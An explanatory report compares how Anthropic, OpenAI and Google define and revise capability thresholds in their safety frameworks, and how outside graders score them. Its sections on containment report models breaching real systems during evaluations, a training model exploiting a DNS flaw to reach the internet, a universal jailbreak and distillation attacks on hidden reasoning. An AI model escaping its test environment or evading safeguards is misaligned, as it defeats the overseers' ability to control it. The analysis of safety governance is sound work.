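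Before version 3.0, Anthropic's policy started with strong future safeguards, which the company could lower if rivals did less. Version 3.0 starts with weaker ones, which the company will strengthen if rivals do more or if it has a clear lead. The two approaches could lead to the same safeguards when everyone knows what the rivals are doing. When nobody knows, the safeguards stay where they started, so they are weaker under version 3.0.

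Anthropic added one rule that can make its obligations stricter. If it has strong evidence that a competitor's protections are more effective, it must make a significant effort to match them, provided it can do so at comparable cost. Williams and Freund welcome this rule and hope other companies will copy it.

### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic had already made this commitment harder to keep by removing a promise to plan its finances for a pause, as Collman and colleagues pointed out in April 2025. Version 3.0 of the policy then removed the commitment. Williams and Freund find it unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it couldn't meet the duties that remain.

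Anthropic's main reason is that the danger depends on what every leading developer does, so a pause by one of them may not reduce it. It also argues that no company can meet the most demanding standards alone. It cites the research organisation RAND, which judged the highest of RAND's own security levels, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, "currently not possible". The level below, meant to stop states from stealing weights, is now only a recommendation to the whole industry. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could have forced the company to stop.

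The first argument depends on how other developers respond. Suppose five developers each have a 1 percent chance per year of causing a catastrophe, or about 5 percent in total. If one pauses and the others don't change, the total falls to about 4 percent. The pause fails to reduce the total only if it makes the other four about 25 percent more dangerous, perhaps because nobody is pushing them to improve their safeguards. But a careful developer may have a risk of only 0.5 percent, in which case the others would need to become only about 12.5 percent more dangerous to cancel the benefit of its pause.

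To show that a pause wouldn't help, Anthropic would therefore need some estimate of how its rivals would respond. Collman and colleagues complained that, as far as they knew, the company had never published a numerical comparison of the risk it creates and the risk it prevents.

Williams and Freund argue that a pause would have been a credible sign of danger and might have pushed governments and competitors to act. A report admitting that the risk is unacceptable, published while the company carries on, would not have the same effect. They add that other developers may use Anthropic's decision to justify weakening their own commitments. If collective action is the problem, Anthropic should also push harder for regulation.

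They still came to view the new policy more favourably, because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. Anthropic also kept its existing protections and agreed to publish regular risk reports. But it could have offered firmer commitments that didn't depend on its rivals, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or board approval before it deploys very capable models.

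OpenAI's pauses show that a leading company can stop some work on its own, at least briefly. It paused for two weeks in August, and in September it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site ITHome. These pauses are weak evidence that Anthropic could have kept its promise, because that promise might have required it to stop until it had a level of security that no company can yet achieve.

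### One label under different release conditions

A capability label describes the underlying model, but the danger to the public also depends on who can use the model and how. Astra is labeled Critical both for ordinary users and for the testers with advanced cyber access. Some of the cyber scores OpenAI published for Astra come from the Daybreak Blue configuration, so they don't show what an ordinary user could get the model to do.

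When people use a model through a company's own service, the company can block requests, watch for suspicious patterns, ban users and fix jailbreaks. After AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, OpenAI could update the safeguards for every user. If the weights had been downloadable, people with copies could have kept using the old version.

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters or monitoring, and can train it further to stop it from refusing requests. Only protections that are difficult to reverse remain, such as removing dangerous material from the training data. The developer can't recall downloaded copies, even if it takes down the download page.

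Under OpenAI's framework, releasing a model's weights is a significant change that can require a new assessment of the model's capabilities and safeguards. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, its testers should also consider what an attacker could achieve by training the model further. Two companies could reasonably give the same model different labels if only one of them planned to release the weights and tested for the effects of further training.

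People can also copy a model's abilities through a company's service. In distillation, someone trains a second model on the first one's outputs, and the second model can gain dangerous skills without the original safeguards. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes a test in which automated attackers tried to recover a model's hidden reasoning, which is especially useful for distillation. They succeeded 54 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2 percent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with the updated ones. So when OpenAI found Astra's safeguards sufficient in September, the model was still seriously vulnerable to determined attempts at distillation.

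A model can still be dangerous when it is kept inside the company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) distinguishes research, internal use and external release, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. During internal use, employees can give a model access to the wider internet, Slack, source code and company infrastructure. An unreleased model can therefore have more access to sensitive systems than its public version.

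### What outsiders can verify

Anyone who can use a model can test whether it refuses dangerous requests. Getting past the safeguards shows a weakness, but failing to get past them proves much less. Outsiders can't test a company's internal monitoring or the security of its model weights this way, and even the company might not know if someone stole the weights.

Under OpenAI's framework, outside experts test the safeguards only if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and good testers are available. OpenAI can also leave sensitive details out of what it publishes. A third party checks each year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, an outside review of a risk report is mandatory only if the model is extremely capable and Anthropic has redacted a significant part of the report. An outside reviewer could therefore confirm that Anthropic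 had followed its procedures without establishing that its safeguards worked.

Outsiders can struggle to establish even basic facts. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

In November, OpenAI signed agreements giving Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire more access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the assessment, they may see unreleased model versions, source code, training data and monitoring systems. The first assessments cover alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. These assessments could provide independent evidence about OpenAI's monitoring, but they aren't a general check on whether hackers could steal the weights or criminals could misuse the public model.

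The assessors also work under restrictions. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

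Sam Altman had promised assessors access like an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, a safety researcher quoted in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (HeadTopics' repost of an NPR report), objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The agreements are better than relying entirely on the company's word, but the assessors may still miss problems that employees discuss only among themselves.

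### Containing models during tests

The Hugging Face break-in exposed a gap in the label system. OpenAI's framework requires testers to use a version of the model that almost never refuses and to give it the best available tools, because an attacker might do the same. A developer therefore has to run a model in a particularly dangerous form before it knows which label the model should get and which safeguards that label requires.

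OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity calls for protections against a model acting on its own, but only for large-scale internal deployment. Before the break-in, the company focused its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier reinforcement-learning runs, and didn't cover every training or test run in which models used tools. Anthropic's safety levels had a similar gap. More than a year earlier, Collman and colleagues had noted that the levels covered deployment and security but included no standard for training or development.

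Anthropic later found that its models had also breached real systems during evaluations. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that Meta disclosed similar incidents. A company's capability labels therefore didn't show whether it could contain its models during testing.

On September 20, containment failed again at OpenAI, 23 days after the company restarted its large training run under stricter requirements. According to ITHome, a research model in training exploited a configuration flaw in DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, and gained limited access to the internet. This led to the 11-day halt. OpenAI has since built a system that can cut off research models' output within 35 seconds. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out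 of the test environment.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It described full safety cases, like those in aviation or nuclear power, as an aspiration. By November 18, OpenAI had introduced safety cases into its own process and was requiring stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. These requirements can delay a model whatever its capability label. In October, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra with a Critical label but held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

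## How have the definitions changed over time?

Anthropic has used the label "ASL-3" since September 2023 and OpenAI has used "High" since December 2023, but both have changed the rules for these labels. Two models with the same label from the same developer may therefore have met different standards.

Definitions have changed in four ways. One is that a developer renames a label, which does little harm to comparisons. Until February 2026, Anthropic used the name AI R&D-5 for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic then dropped the name but kept essentially the same test.

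A developer can also reword a threshold so that it covers different models, as Anthropic did in May 2026 with its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. It can narrow a label's scope, as Anthropic did in May 2025 when it decided that its ASL-3 security standard no longer had to stop theft by some of its own employees. Or it can remove a label, as OpenAI did when it stopped rating persuasion in April 2025. An OpenAI model with no persuasion rating may therefore be more persuasive than an older one that had a rating.

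| Date | Framework | Main change to the labels |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic 1.0 | First AI Safety Levels |
| December 2023 | OpenAI (Beta) | Four levels, from Low to Critical |
| May 2024 | Google | First Critical Capability Levels |
| October 2024 | Anthropic 2.0 | "ASL" refers only to safeguards; AI research threshold added |
| February 2025 | Google | Security recommendations for individual levels |
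| March 2025 | Anthropic 2.1 | AI research threshold split in two; upper weapons threshold added |
| April 2025 | OpenAI 2 | Low, Medium and persuasion removed |
| May 2025 | Anthropic 2.2 | Fewer insiders covered by ASL-3 security |
| September 2025 | Google | Level for harmful manipulation added |
| February 2026 | Anthropic 3.0 | Cyber category, AI R&D-4 and ASL-4 removed |
| April 2026 | Anthropic 3.1 | Meaning of doubled progress clarified |
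| April 2026 | Google | Tracked Capability Levels added |
| May 2026 | Anthropic 3.3 | Upper weapons threshold reworded |
| July 2026 | Anthropic 3.4 | Merely steady progress ruled out as a crossing |

Version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy, also from April 2026, changed who oversees the risk reports and left the thresholds alone.

### Anthropic's first two versions

The first version of Anthropic's policy treated the ability to replicate autonomously as a reason to apply ASL-3. In version 2.0, Anthropic changed this threshold to a checkpoint that would lead to more testing and faster preparation of safeguards but wouldn't trigger ASL-3 by itself. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) explains that the company had wanted some threshold in place while it worked out what the dangers were, but no longer believed that the level of replication ability it had first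 considered required ASL-3.

Anthropic also removed most of the numbers from its policy. The first version required it to run tests it had specified in advance, repeat them every three months and leave a sixfold safety buffer. The second required it to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic reasoned that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. That is a fair reason, but outsiders can check whether a model passed a fixed test much more easily than they can check an argument.

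At the same time, Anthropic listed four ways it had fallen short of its first policy. It relaxed the rules for two of them. After finishing one round of tests three days late, it lengthened the interval between rounds to six months. It also dropped the sixfold buffer, which it had failed to establish in one domain. To address its weak elicitation, it changed its practice rather than the rule and began tracking the gaps.

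In version 2.1, Anthropic split its AI research threshold in two. AI R&D-4 covered the ability to automate an entry-level researcher's job, and AI R&D-5 covered the ability to dramatically accelerate effective scaling. Anthropic estimated that effective scale had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, multiplying gains of 4.2 times from computing power, 2.8 times from better algorithms and 3 times from improvements made after training. Two years of that growth in one year would be 35 × 35, or 1,225-fold, which the company rounded to 1,000.

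After the split, AI R&D-4 required ASL-3 security and the affirmative case about misalignment. AI R&D-5 required at least ASL-4 security, which would have to keep out thieves working for a state.

### Eight days before the first ASL-3 model

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on May 14, 2025, eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. The new version changed only the ASL-3 security standard. The earlier wording had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats the standard had to protect against. The new wording excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" insiders, which Anthropic defined as those who have standing access to the systems that process model weights or can request temporary access.

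Anthropic argued that the dangers behind ASL-3 didn't require protection against these people. In its weapons scenario, the harm comes from large numbers of users getting an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. In its AI research scenario, a model sabotages the company from inside, without anyone stealing it.

The first argument is weaker if the thief publishes the weights, because one theft would then give everyone a copy without safeguards. The timing also matters to anyone who had read the earlier versions, because Opus 4 met the ASL-3 security standard as it stood that month, which was less demanding than the one Anthropic had described in March.

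### Version 3.0 and the meaning of doubled progress

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy, dropped its commitment to pause, and changed the role of the AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The old policy had specified safeguards, at least in outline, for two levels beyond current abilities. Williams and Freund note that the new one covers only the next level and no longer mentions ASL-4. ASL-3, previously one level in a series, became the name for a set of protections that Anthropic already had and promised to keep. A model can now be far more capable than Opus 4 without being assigned a higher level.

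Anthropic removed cyber operations and radiological and nuclear weapons from its policy. Williams and Freund found no explanation for the removals in the new policy, and suggest that Anthropic may now consider these risks unlikely to cause a catastrophe. However, Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated network attack in April.

Anthropic also removed the AI R&D-4 threshold, two weeks after judging that Claude Opus 4.6 was still below it. This ended its requirement to write a case about misalignment risks, though Anthropic now recommends that the whole industry make a similar argument and may address some of the same points in its risk reports. Anthropic added a category for high-stakes sabotage by models.

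That left doubled progress as the test for AI research. Readers pointed out that the wording could also refer to researchers' productivity, and Anthropic ruled out that reading in version 3.1. It called this a clarification that didn't significantly change the policy, but anyone who had thought the threshold referred to productivity would now expect a company to reach it later.

Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the announcement through the company's filings for its stock-market listing. In an earlier filing, Anthropic had warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it determined that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2,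 dated November 9, Anthropic wrote that it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold but was uncertain.

Zinner points out that both statements can be true. They also have a precedent, because AI R&D-5 had covered projected as well as observed progress. But this kind of label describes where a company is heading, so it can't be used to compare models. Later in November, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

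### How Anthropic reworded its upper weapons threshold

In March 2025, Anthropic introduced an upper weapons threshold, originally called CBRN-4, for attackers who already have some expertise. In version 3.0 of its safety policy, it replaced this with a threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic then acknowledged in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that, read literally, the new threshold covered many existing models. On May 26, 2026, it revised the wording in version 3.3 "to better track the threat model of concern", according to its change log.

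The definition has moved a long way since 2025.

| | CBRN-4 (version 2.2, May 2025) | New chemical and biological weapons (since May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | Moderately resourced state programmes with expert teams | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes |
| What the help achieves | People with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists come close to a world-class state bioweapons team | The team no longer needs to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists |
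| Which weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, whether new or not | Chemical or biological, able to cause an event at least comparable to COVID-19 |
| Expected safeguards | ASL-4, which Anthropic never defined | At least ASL-3 |

CBRN-4 shows how a threshold for experts can cover more than its writers intend. Its summary counted "substantially accelerating existing processes" as one form of uplift, which arguably includes a model that halves the time a team of biologists spends reading papers and planning experiments. But a model that only saves experts time is much less worrying than one that supplies knowledge they couldn't otherwise get. Anthropic's fuller definition, in an appendix, set a higher bar than the summary.

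The newer definition depends on whether the AI can take the place of a particular kind of person. This is clearer, because ordinary help with reading and planning no longer counts, but it is still difficult to test. A direct trial would compare teams that have the model with teams that have a world-leading specialist, and only a few hundred such specialists exist. Anthropic will probably have to rely on expert opinion about what the model could replace.

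Anthropic made the threshold harder to cross, but the admission about existing models suggests that it was correcting a mistake. If many older models met the February 2026 wording, they met it from the day Anthropic adopted it, so no new model had caused the problem. The correction could still have gone too far, because many stricter wordings would have excluded the older models, and Anthropic chose one when it already had test results for its newest model.

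### OpenAI's move from four levels to two

OpenAI made most of its changes at once, in April 2025. It kept only the top two of its four levels and dropped the separate score for risk after safeguards, so both labels now describe ability alone. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines High as ability that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical as ability that could open unprecedented new ones. A model below High no longer gets a label, so readers can't tell a nearly harmless model from one just short of High.

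The change made OpenAI look more permissive than it may have been. Fortune contrasted OpenAI's new willingness to release "high risk" models with its earlier promise not to release anything above "medium risk". But the earlier limit applied only to the score after safeguards, so OpenAI could already have released a model that scored High before safeguards if they lowered its score to Medium. Under the 2025 framework, the same model would keep the label High after release.

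OpenAI had planned to score its models a second time on its dangerous-capability tests, with the safeguards on. According to the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, this second score was of little use, because a safeguarded model will usually refuse a plain request and so would score well even if a determined user could get round the safeguards. The newer approach is better because it assesses how robust the safeguards are.

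OpenAI also adopted five criteria for the abilities it tracks. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. It moved persuasion out of the framework and reclassified autonomous replication and nuclear and radiological threats as research categories, which have no thresholds.

Critics disagreed about these removals. The commentary supported dropping persuasion but remained somewhat worried about manipulation and deception. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the framework now covers only specific dangers that someone has already named and can measure. The 2023 version had a category for "unknown unknowns", but the commentary argued that the category never made sense and that OpenAI ignored it.

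In 2023, OpenAI promised that qualified third parties would audit its scores. In 2025, it replaced this with outside review when it thinks a release warrants it, but its announcement didn't mention the change. The commentary called the new wording weaker but more honest, because OpenAI hadn't kept the original promise.

Even specialist reporters can lose track of which version applies. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) still listed harmful persuasion as a category in OpenAI's framework, almost sixteen months after OpenAI had removed that category.

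OpenAI announced another rewrite of its Preparedness Framework on August 18, 2026. Constantin reports that the company says the framework no longer fits the systems it is building. The rewrite appears unfinished. On September 1, OpenAI designated Astra Critical under the existing framework, and on September 28 it was still working out how to codify its new training practices. The posts listed on OpenAI's *Safety* page between October 7 and November 9 include an update to its rules for model behaviour, but no new Preparedness Framework. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, it still used the labels High and Critical.

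### Google's additions

Google DeepMind has mostly added to its framework. After the first edition, it widened the biosecurity category to include chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. It has kept radiological and nuclear weapons, although OpenAI and Anthropic dropped them from their frameworks.

Google added a level for harmful manipulation in September 2025, five months after OpenAI had removed its persuasion category. That year, Anthropic recognised the potential risks of highly persuasive AI but thought the ability was too poorly understood to include in its commitments.

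In April 2026, Google added Tracked Capability Levels, which cover part of the range once covered by the Medium level that OpenAI had removed a year earlier. The three frameworks looked broadly alike in 2024, but these changes have made their labels harder to match.

### Did the developers learn, or did they lower the bar?

Developers that rewrite a threshold usually explain that the old wording didn't work, which is often plausible. The companies wrote their first frameworks before anyone had built the models they were meant to cover, and Anthropic found that its thresholds were "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. A company that kept unworkable wording would have to apply strict safeguards to harmless models or quietly ignore its own rules.

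The more suspicious explanation is that a company changes a definition when a model gets close to the threshold, to avoid having to add safeguards or delay the release. Nobody outside the company can stop this, because the developer writes the rules and runs the tests.

Timing alone doesn't show whether a company is clarifying a definition or weakening it. Companies tend to discover that a definition is vague when they have to apply it to a real model, which is also when they have the strongest motive to weaken it. In either case, we would expect definitions to change as models approach the threshold. A change made while every model is far below the threshold is better evidence of good faith than a late change is of bad faith.

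Retesting old models would give stronger evidence. If a model from two years ago meets the old wording and nobody considers it dangerous, the wording was wrong. If only the newest model meets it, the developer has probably changed the standard rather than corrected the wording. METR did something similar when it changed its tests in January 2026 and recalculated the scores of older models. None of the three companies is known to have published new ratings for a full set of old models under a new threshold.

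Published comparisons also help, because readers can see exactly which words changed. Anthropic offers marked-up comparisons for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3. It lists none for 2.0 or 3.0, its two largest rewrites, though it did publish explanations of both. Readers can also check whether a company dropped the safeguards attached to a definition when it changed the wording, since a company that is only correcting the wording has no need to drop them.

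By these standards, the rewording of the upper weapons threshold looks mostly like a correction, because the wording already covered older models and Anthropic kept the safeguards. The removal of AI R&D-4 looks more like a lowered bar. Anthropic's newest model was close to the threshold, the company had complained that the assessment was subjective, not that the wording covered harmless models, and a firm duty was dropped too. Whether a model doubles progress isn't obviously easier to measure than whether it can do a junior researcher's job. The change to insider threats is somewhere in between, because Anthropic gave a reasoned argument for it but the timing suited the company very well.

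Some evidence also counts against the suspicion that developers change definitions to avoid meeting them. In May 2025, Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Opus 4, although it could have reworded its lower weapons threshold instead. OpenAI gave Astra the Critical label under its existing definition, two weeks after announcing that it would rewrite the framework. Anthropic also declared the doubled-progress threshold met, even though its clarifications in April and July had both made it harder to meet.

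The last example is weaker than it looks, because by then the threshold no longer committed Anthropic to ASL-4 security, only to nonbinding goals. Companies may be more honest about a threshold when crossing it requires little of them.

The next revision could test both explanations. In early November 2026, Anthropic was considering a policy update that would preserve human control over the development of frontier models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. Adding firm duties to a threshold it has already crossed would be good evidence that the company doesn't revise its policy only to make it easier to follow.

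### Comparing labels from different versions

Some comparisons remain valid after a definition changes. If the new threshold is strictly harder to meet than the old one, a model that meets the new threshold would also have met the old one, and a model that fell short of the old threshold would also fall short of the new one. But a model that met the old threshold might not meet the new one, and one that falls short of the new threshold might still have met the old one.

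Anthropic judged in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its AI research threshold, and in November it judged the same of Claude Mythos 5.2. By then the threshold had changed from automating a junior researcher's job to doubling the pace of progress, so Mythos 5.2 might be able to do that whole job and still not cross it. A reader who saw only "not crossed" twice could be misled into thinking that nothing important had changed in nine months.

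OpenAI's recent labels are easier to compare with each other. OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent in July 2025 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 under the same written definitions, although its tests and safeguards changed in between. Those definitions will no longer apply once OpenAI publishes its rewrite. If the company redefines Critical and doesn't rate Astra again under the new wording, readers won't be able to tell whether a later Critical model is more dangerous than Astra or has only met a different definition.

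## Can outside graders make developers comparable?

Outside graders have tried to put developers on one scale in two ways. Some score the promises and disclosures that companies publish against a list of good practices. Others give every company's model the same prompts and grade the answers. Neither method has yet produced a grade for how much harm a model's abilities could do, which is what a capability label describes.

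### Scoring twelve frameworks on 65 criteria

The most detailed scoring of published frameworks comes from SaferAI, a non-profit research organisation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses the same twelve companies that METR catalogued. Its 65 criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and fall into four groups: how a company identifies risks, how it decides which risks are acceptable, how it reduces them, and who makes and checks the decisions. Each group counts for a quarter of the total score, and the criteria within a group have different weights.

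One criterion measures whether a company has defined, at least in words, the most risk it will accept in every domain it covers. The possible scores are 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100 percent. Meta gets 75 because it lists the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent in each domain, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. xAI sets a more exact limit for misuse, at more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but gets 50 because it sets none for losing control of a model. Google DeepMind gets 10 because it refers to a heightened risk of severe harm without defining either term, and says it has no risk acceptance criteria for misalignment.

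Meta scores 75 on one criterion but averages only 22 percent across the set, which is still the highest average of the twelve companies. Almost every company scores between 0 and 10 percent on the related criteria, which cover whether it states its limit as a combination of probability and severity, and how it arrived at that limit.

The weights further reduce how much some results affect the total. xAI scores 58 percent for risk culture, partly because it lets employees report breaches of its framework anonymously. Risk culture makes up a tenth of the governance score, and governance makes up a quarter of the total, so this result contributes only about 1.5 of the 16 percentage points in xAI's total.

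Overall, Anthropic scores 34 percent and OpenAI 33. G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, comes third with 24, followed by Meta with 21 and Google DeepMind with 20. Cohere is last with 8, and the median is 18. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework. They also call their criteria aspirational, since AI companies have had only a few years to develop practices that took other industries decades.

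A company that matched the best of the twelve companies' commitments on every criterion would score 54 percent in the latest version of the study. In an earlier version, it would have scored 52 percent, and the top company scored 35 percent. This hypothetical company would have Amazon's nearly three pages of detail on protecting model weights, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, G42's annual external audits and Anthropic's fixed schedule for repeating tests. Each of these is possible for at least one company, though this doesn't quite prove that a single company could manage all of them.

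Governance has the most room for improvement, since the imaginary company would score 75 percent and the median is 20. On deciding which risks are acceptable, the best commitments combined score only 39 percent. No company gives a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1 percent. All twelve score zero on promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators publish. METR encountered this weakness when it needed OpenAI's approval for its report on GPT-5.6 Sol.

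Anthropic ranked first for a policy that is no longer in force. Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2, from May 2025, and gave it 50 percent for its commitment to stop if safeguards fell short. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment. Google's score, by contrast, now understates its policy. Google was marked down on thresholds partly because it mostly had a single level in each domain, and it has since added the Tracked Capability Levels.

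### The Future of Life Institute's index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades much more than frameworks. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The indicators include tests for dangerous abilities, whistleblower policies, military work and lawsuits over harm to users.

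The institute's staff collected evidence up to June 3, 2026, from company documents, research, benchmark results and news reports. They also sent out a survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the domains they knew about. Each expert gave a company one letter grade per domain, rather than one per indicator, and decided which indicators mattered most. The institute converted the letters to numbers on the US grade scale, averaged the experts' grades in each domain, and averaged the six domain scores to get the overall score.

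| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
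| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The numerical scores are a better guide than the letter grades. A C+ is worth 2.3 on this scale and a B- is worth 2.7, but the scorecard seems to round down, so Anthropic's 2.66 becomes a C+ although it is much closer to a B-. OpenAI got a C+ in the previous edition and missed it by 0.02 in this one, although the text of the report still gives it a C+. If the institute rounded to the nearest grade, xAI and DeepSeek would get a D- and only Mistral would fail.

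The reviewers objected most strongly to broken or weakened promises. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came close to a danger threshold. Some had made the pledge depend on what competitors do. The index describes the pause commitments in earlier versions of Google DeepMind's framework as effectively void. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

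Even so, the panel gave Anthropic a B-, its highest grade for safety frameworks. The grade is compatible with the criticism because Anthropic's framework was also the most detailed, with more definitions, clearer responsibilities and some outside review. But a reader who takes the B- as a sign that Anthropic would stop if it had to is relying on the part of the framework that the reviewers criticised.

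The panel also found that none of the nine companies had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model it was assessed on, although several of the thresholds companies use to award labels depend on how much a model helps a novice. Almost none had a truly independent review of its tests.

The evidence stops more than a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so OpenAI's grade reflects neither that accident nor OpenAI's response, the pauses in August and September. The Future of Life Institute still listed the summer edition as its index at the start of December 2026.

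### Where the two rankings agree

Five companies appear in both rankings.

| Company | Stelling and colleagues, total | Future of Life Institute, overall | Future of Life Institute, safety frameworks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ (2.66) | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C (2.28) | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | D+ (1.32) | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C (2.01) | C |
| xAI | 16% | F (0.65) | D |

The order is the same except that Meta and Google DeepMind change places. This agreement would be more impressive if the graders had worked separately, but for its safety frameworks domain the institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence, and its own panel did only the scoring. The institute's order stays the same if we leave out that domain and average the other five letter grades, with Anthropic first, followed by OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

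The graders disagree over Meta and Google DeepMind mostly because they count different things. Stelling and colleagues looked only at frameworks. Meta's framework describes in more detail how its models could lead to a catastrophe and how it will monitor them after release, while Google DeepMind's more often uses phrases such as "if deemed necessary", which lowered its score. The institute also counted testing, research, products and conduct. It gave Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment and Meta a D+, and it marked Meta down for harm to children, citing a $375 million jury finding.

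That doesn't explain why the institute's panel also preferred Google DeepMind on frameworks alone. One possible reason is that the panel had newer documents, including Google's April 2026 edition. Another is that its reviewers could choose their own weights, and they credited Google DeepMind for matching its security levels to RAND's. The gaps, one percentage point in one ranking and one step in the other, are too small to show which company has the better framework.

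### Grading models on shared prompts

MLCommons, an industry consortium best known for speed tests of AI hardware, also grades AI models. In its AILuminate benchmark, first released in December 2024, MLCommons gives every model the same kind of prompts on twelve hazards, including violent crime, hate, self-harm, defamation and privacy. Automated evaluators judge every answer against the same set of rules. Developers can practise on some prompts, but MLCommons keeps the ones it uses for official grades secret.

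Four of the five grades in that first version depend on how a model compares with a reference system.

| Grade | Share of answers that break the rules | If the reference system's share is 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.1%, whatever the reference system does | Below 0.1% |
| Very good | Less than half the reference system's share | Below 2% |
| Good | Between half and one and a half times | 2% to 6% |
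| Fair | Between one and a half and three times | 6% to 12% |
| Poor | More than three times | Above 12% |

MLCommons' grading solves several of the problems with developers' own tests. The prompts, scoring and grade boundaries are the same for everyone, so two models graded on the same version are comparable on what that version measures. But the reference system introduces a moving baseline, like the one in Amazon's thresholds. If MLCommons replaced the reference system with a safer one, an unchanged model could drop from "good" to "fair".

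But AILuminate mostly measures everyday harms, not catastrophic ones. One of its twelve hazard categories covers weapons that kill indiscriminately, including chemical and biological ones, but it tests whether the model gives an unacceptable answer, not whether the answer would help anyone build a weapon. A model with dangerous knowledge can therefore do well by refusing to share it, as it can under xAI's limit on restricted biology questions. A weak model that gives useless weapon instructions would get a low grade even though it poses little danger. The first version also used only single prompts, so it didn't test how models respond to an attacker who keeps trying.

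The Future of Life Institute's index has the same difficulty in its current harms domain, which includes four sets of shared safety benchmarks. Its reviewers said passing them amounts to little more than basic functionality, and the institute treats benchmark results as a minimum standard. OpenAI did well on the benchmarks but got a C in that domain, where reviewers also considered a lawsuit over a user's death. A reader who sees only the C can't tell how the model behaved in the tests.

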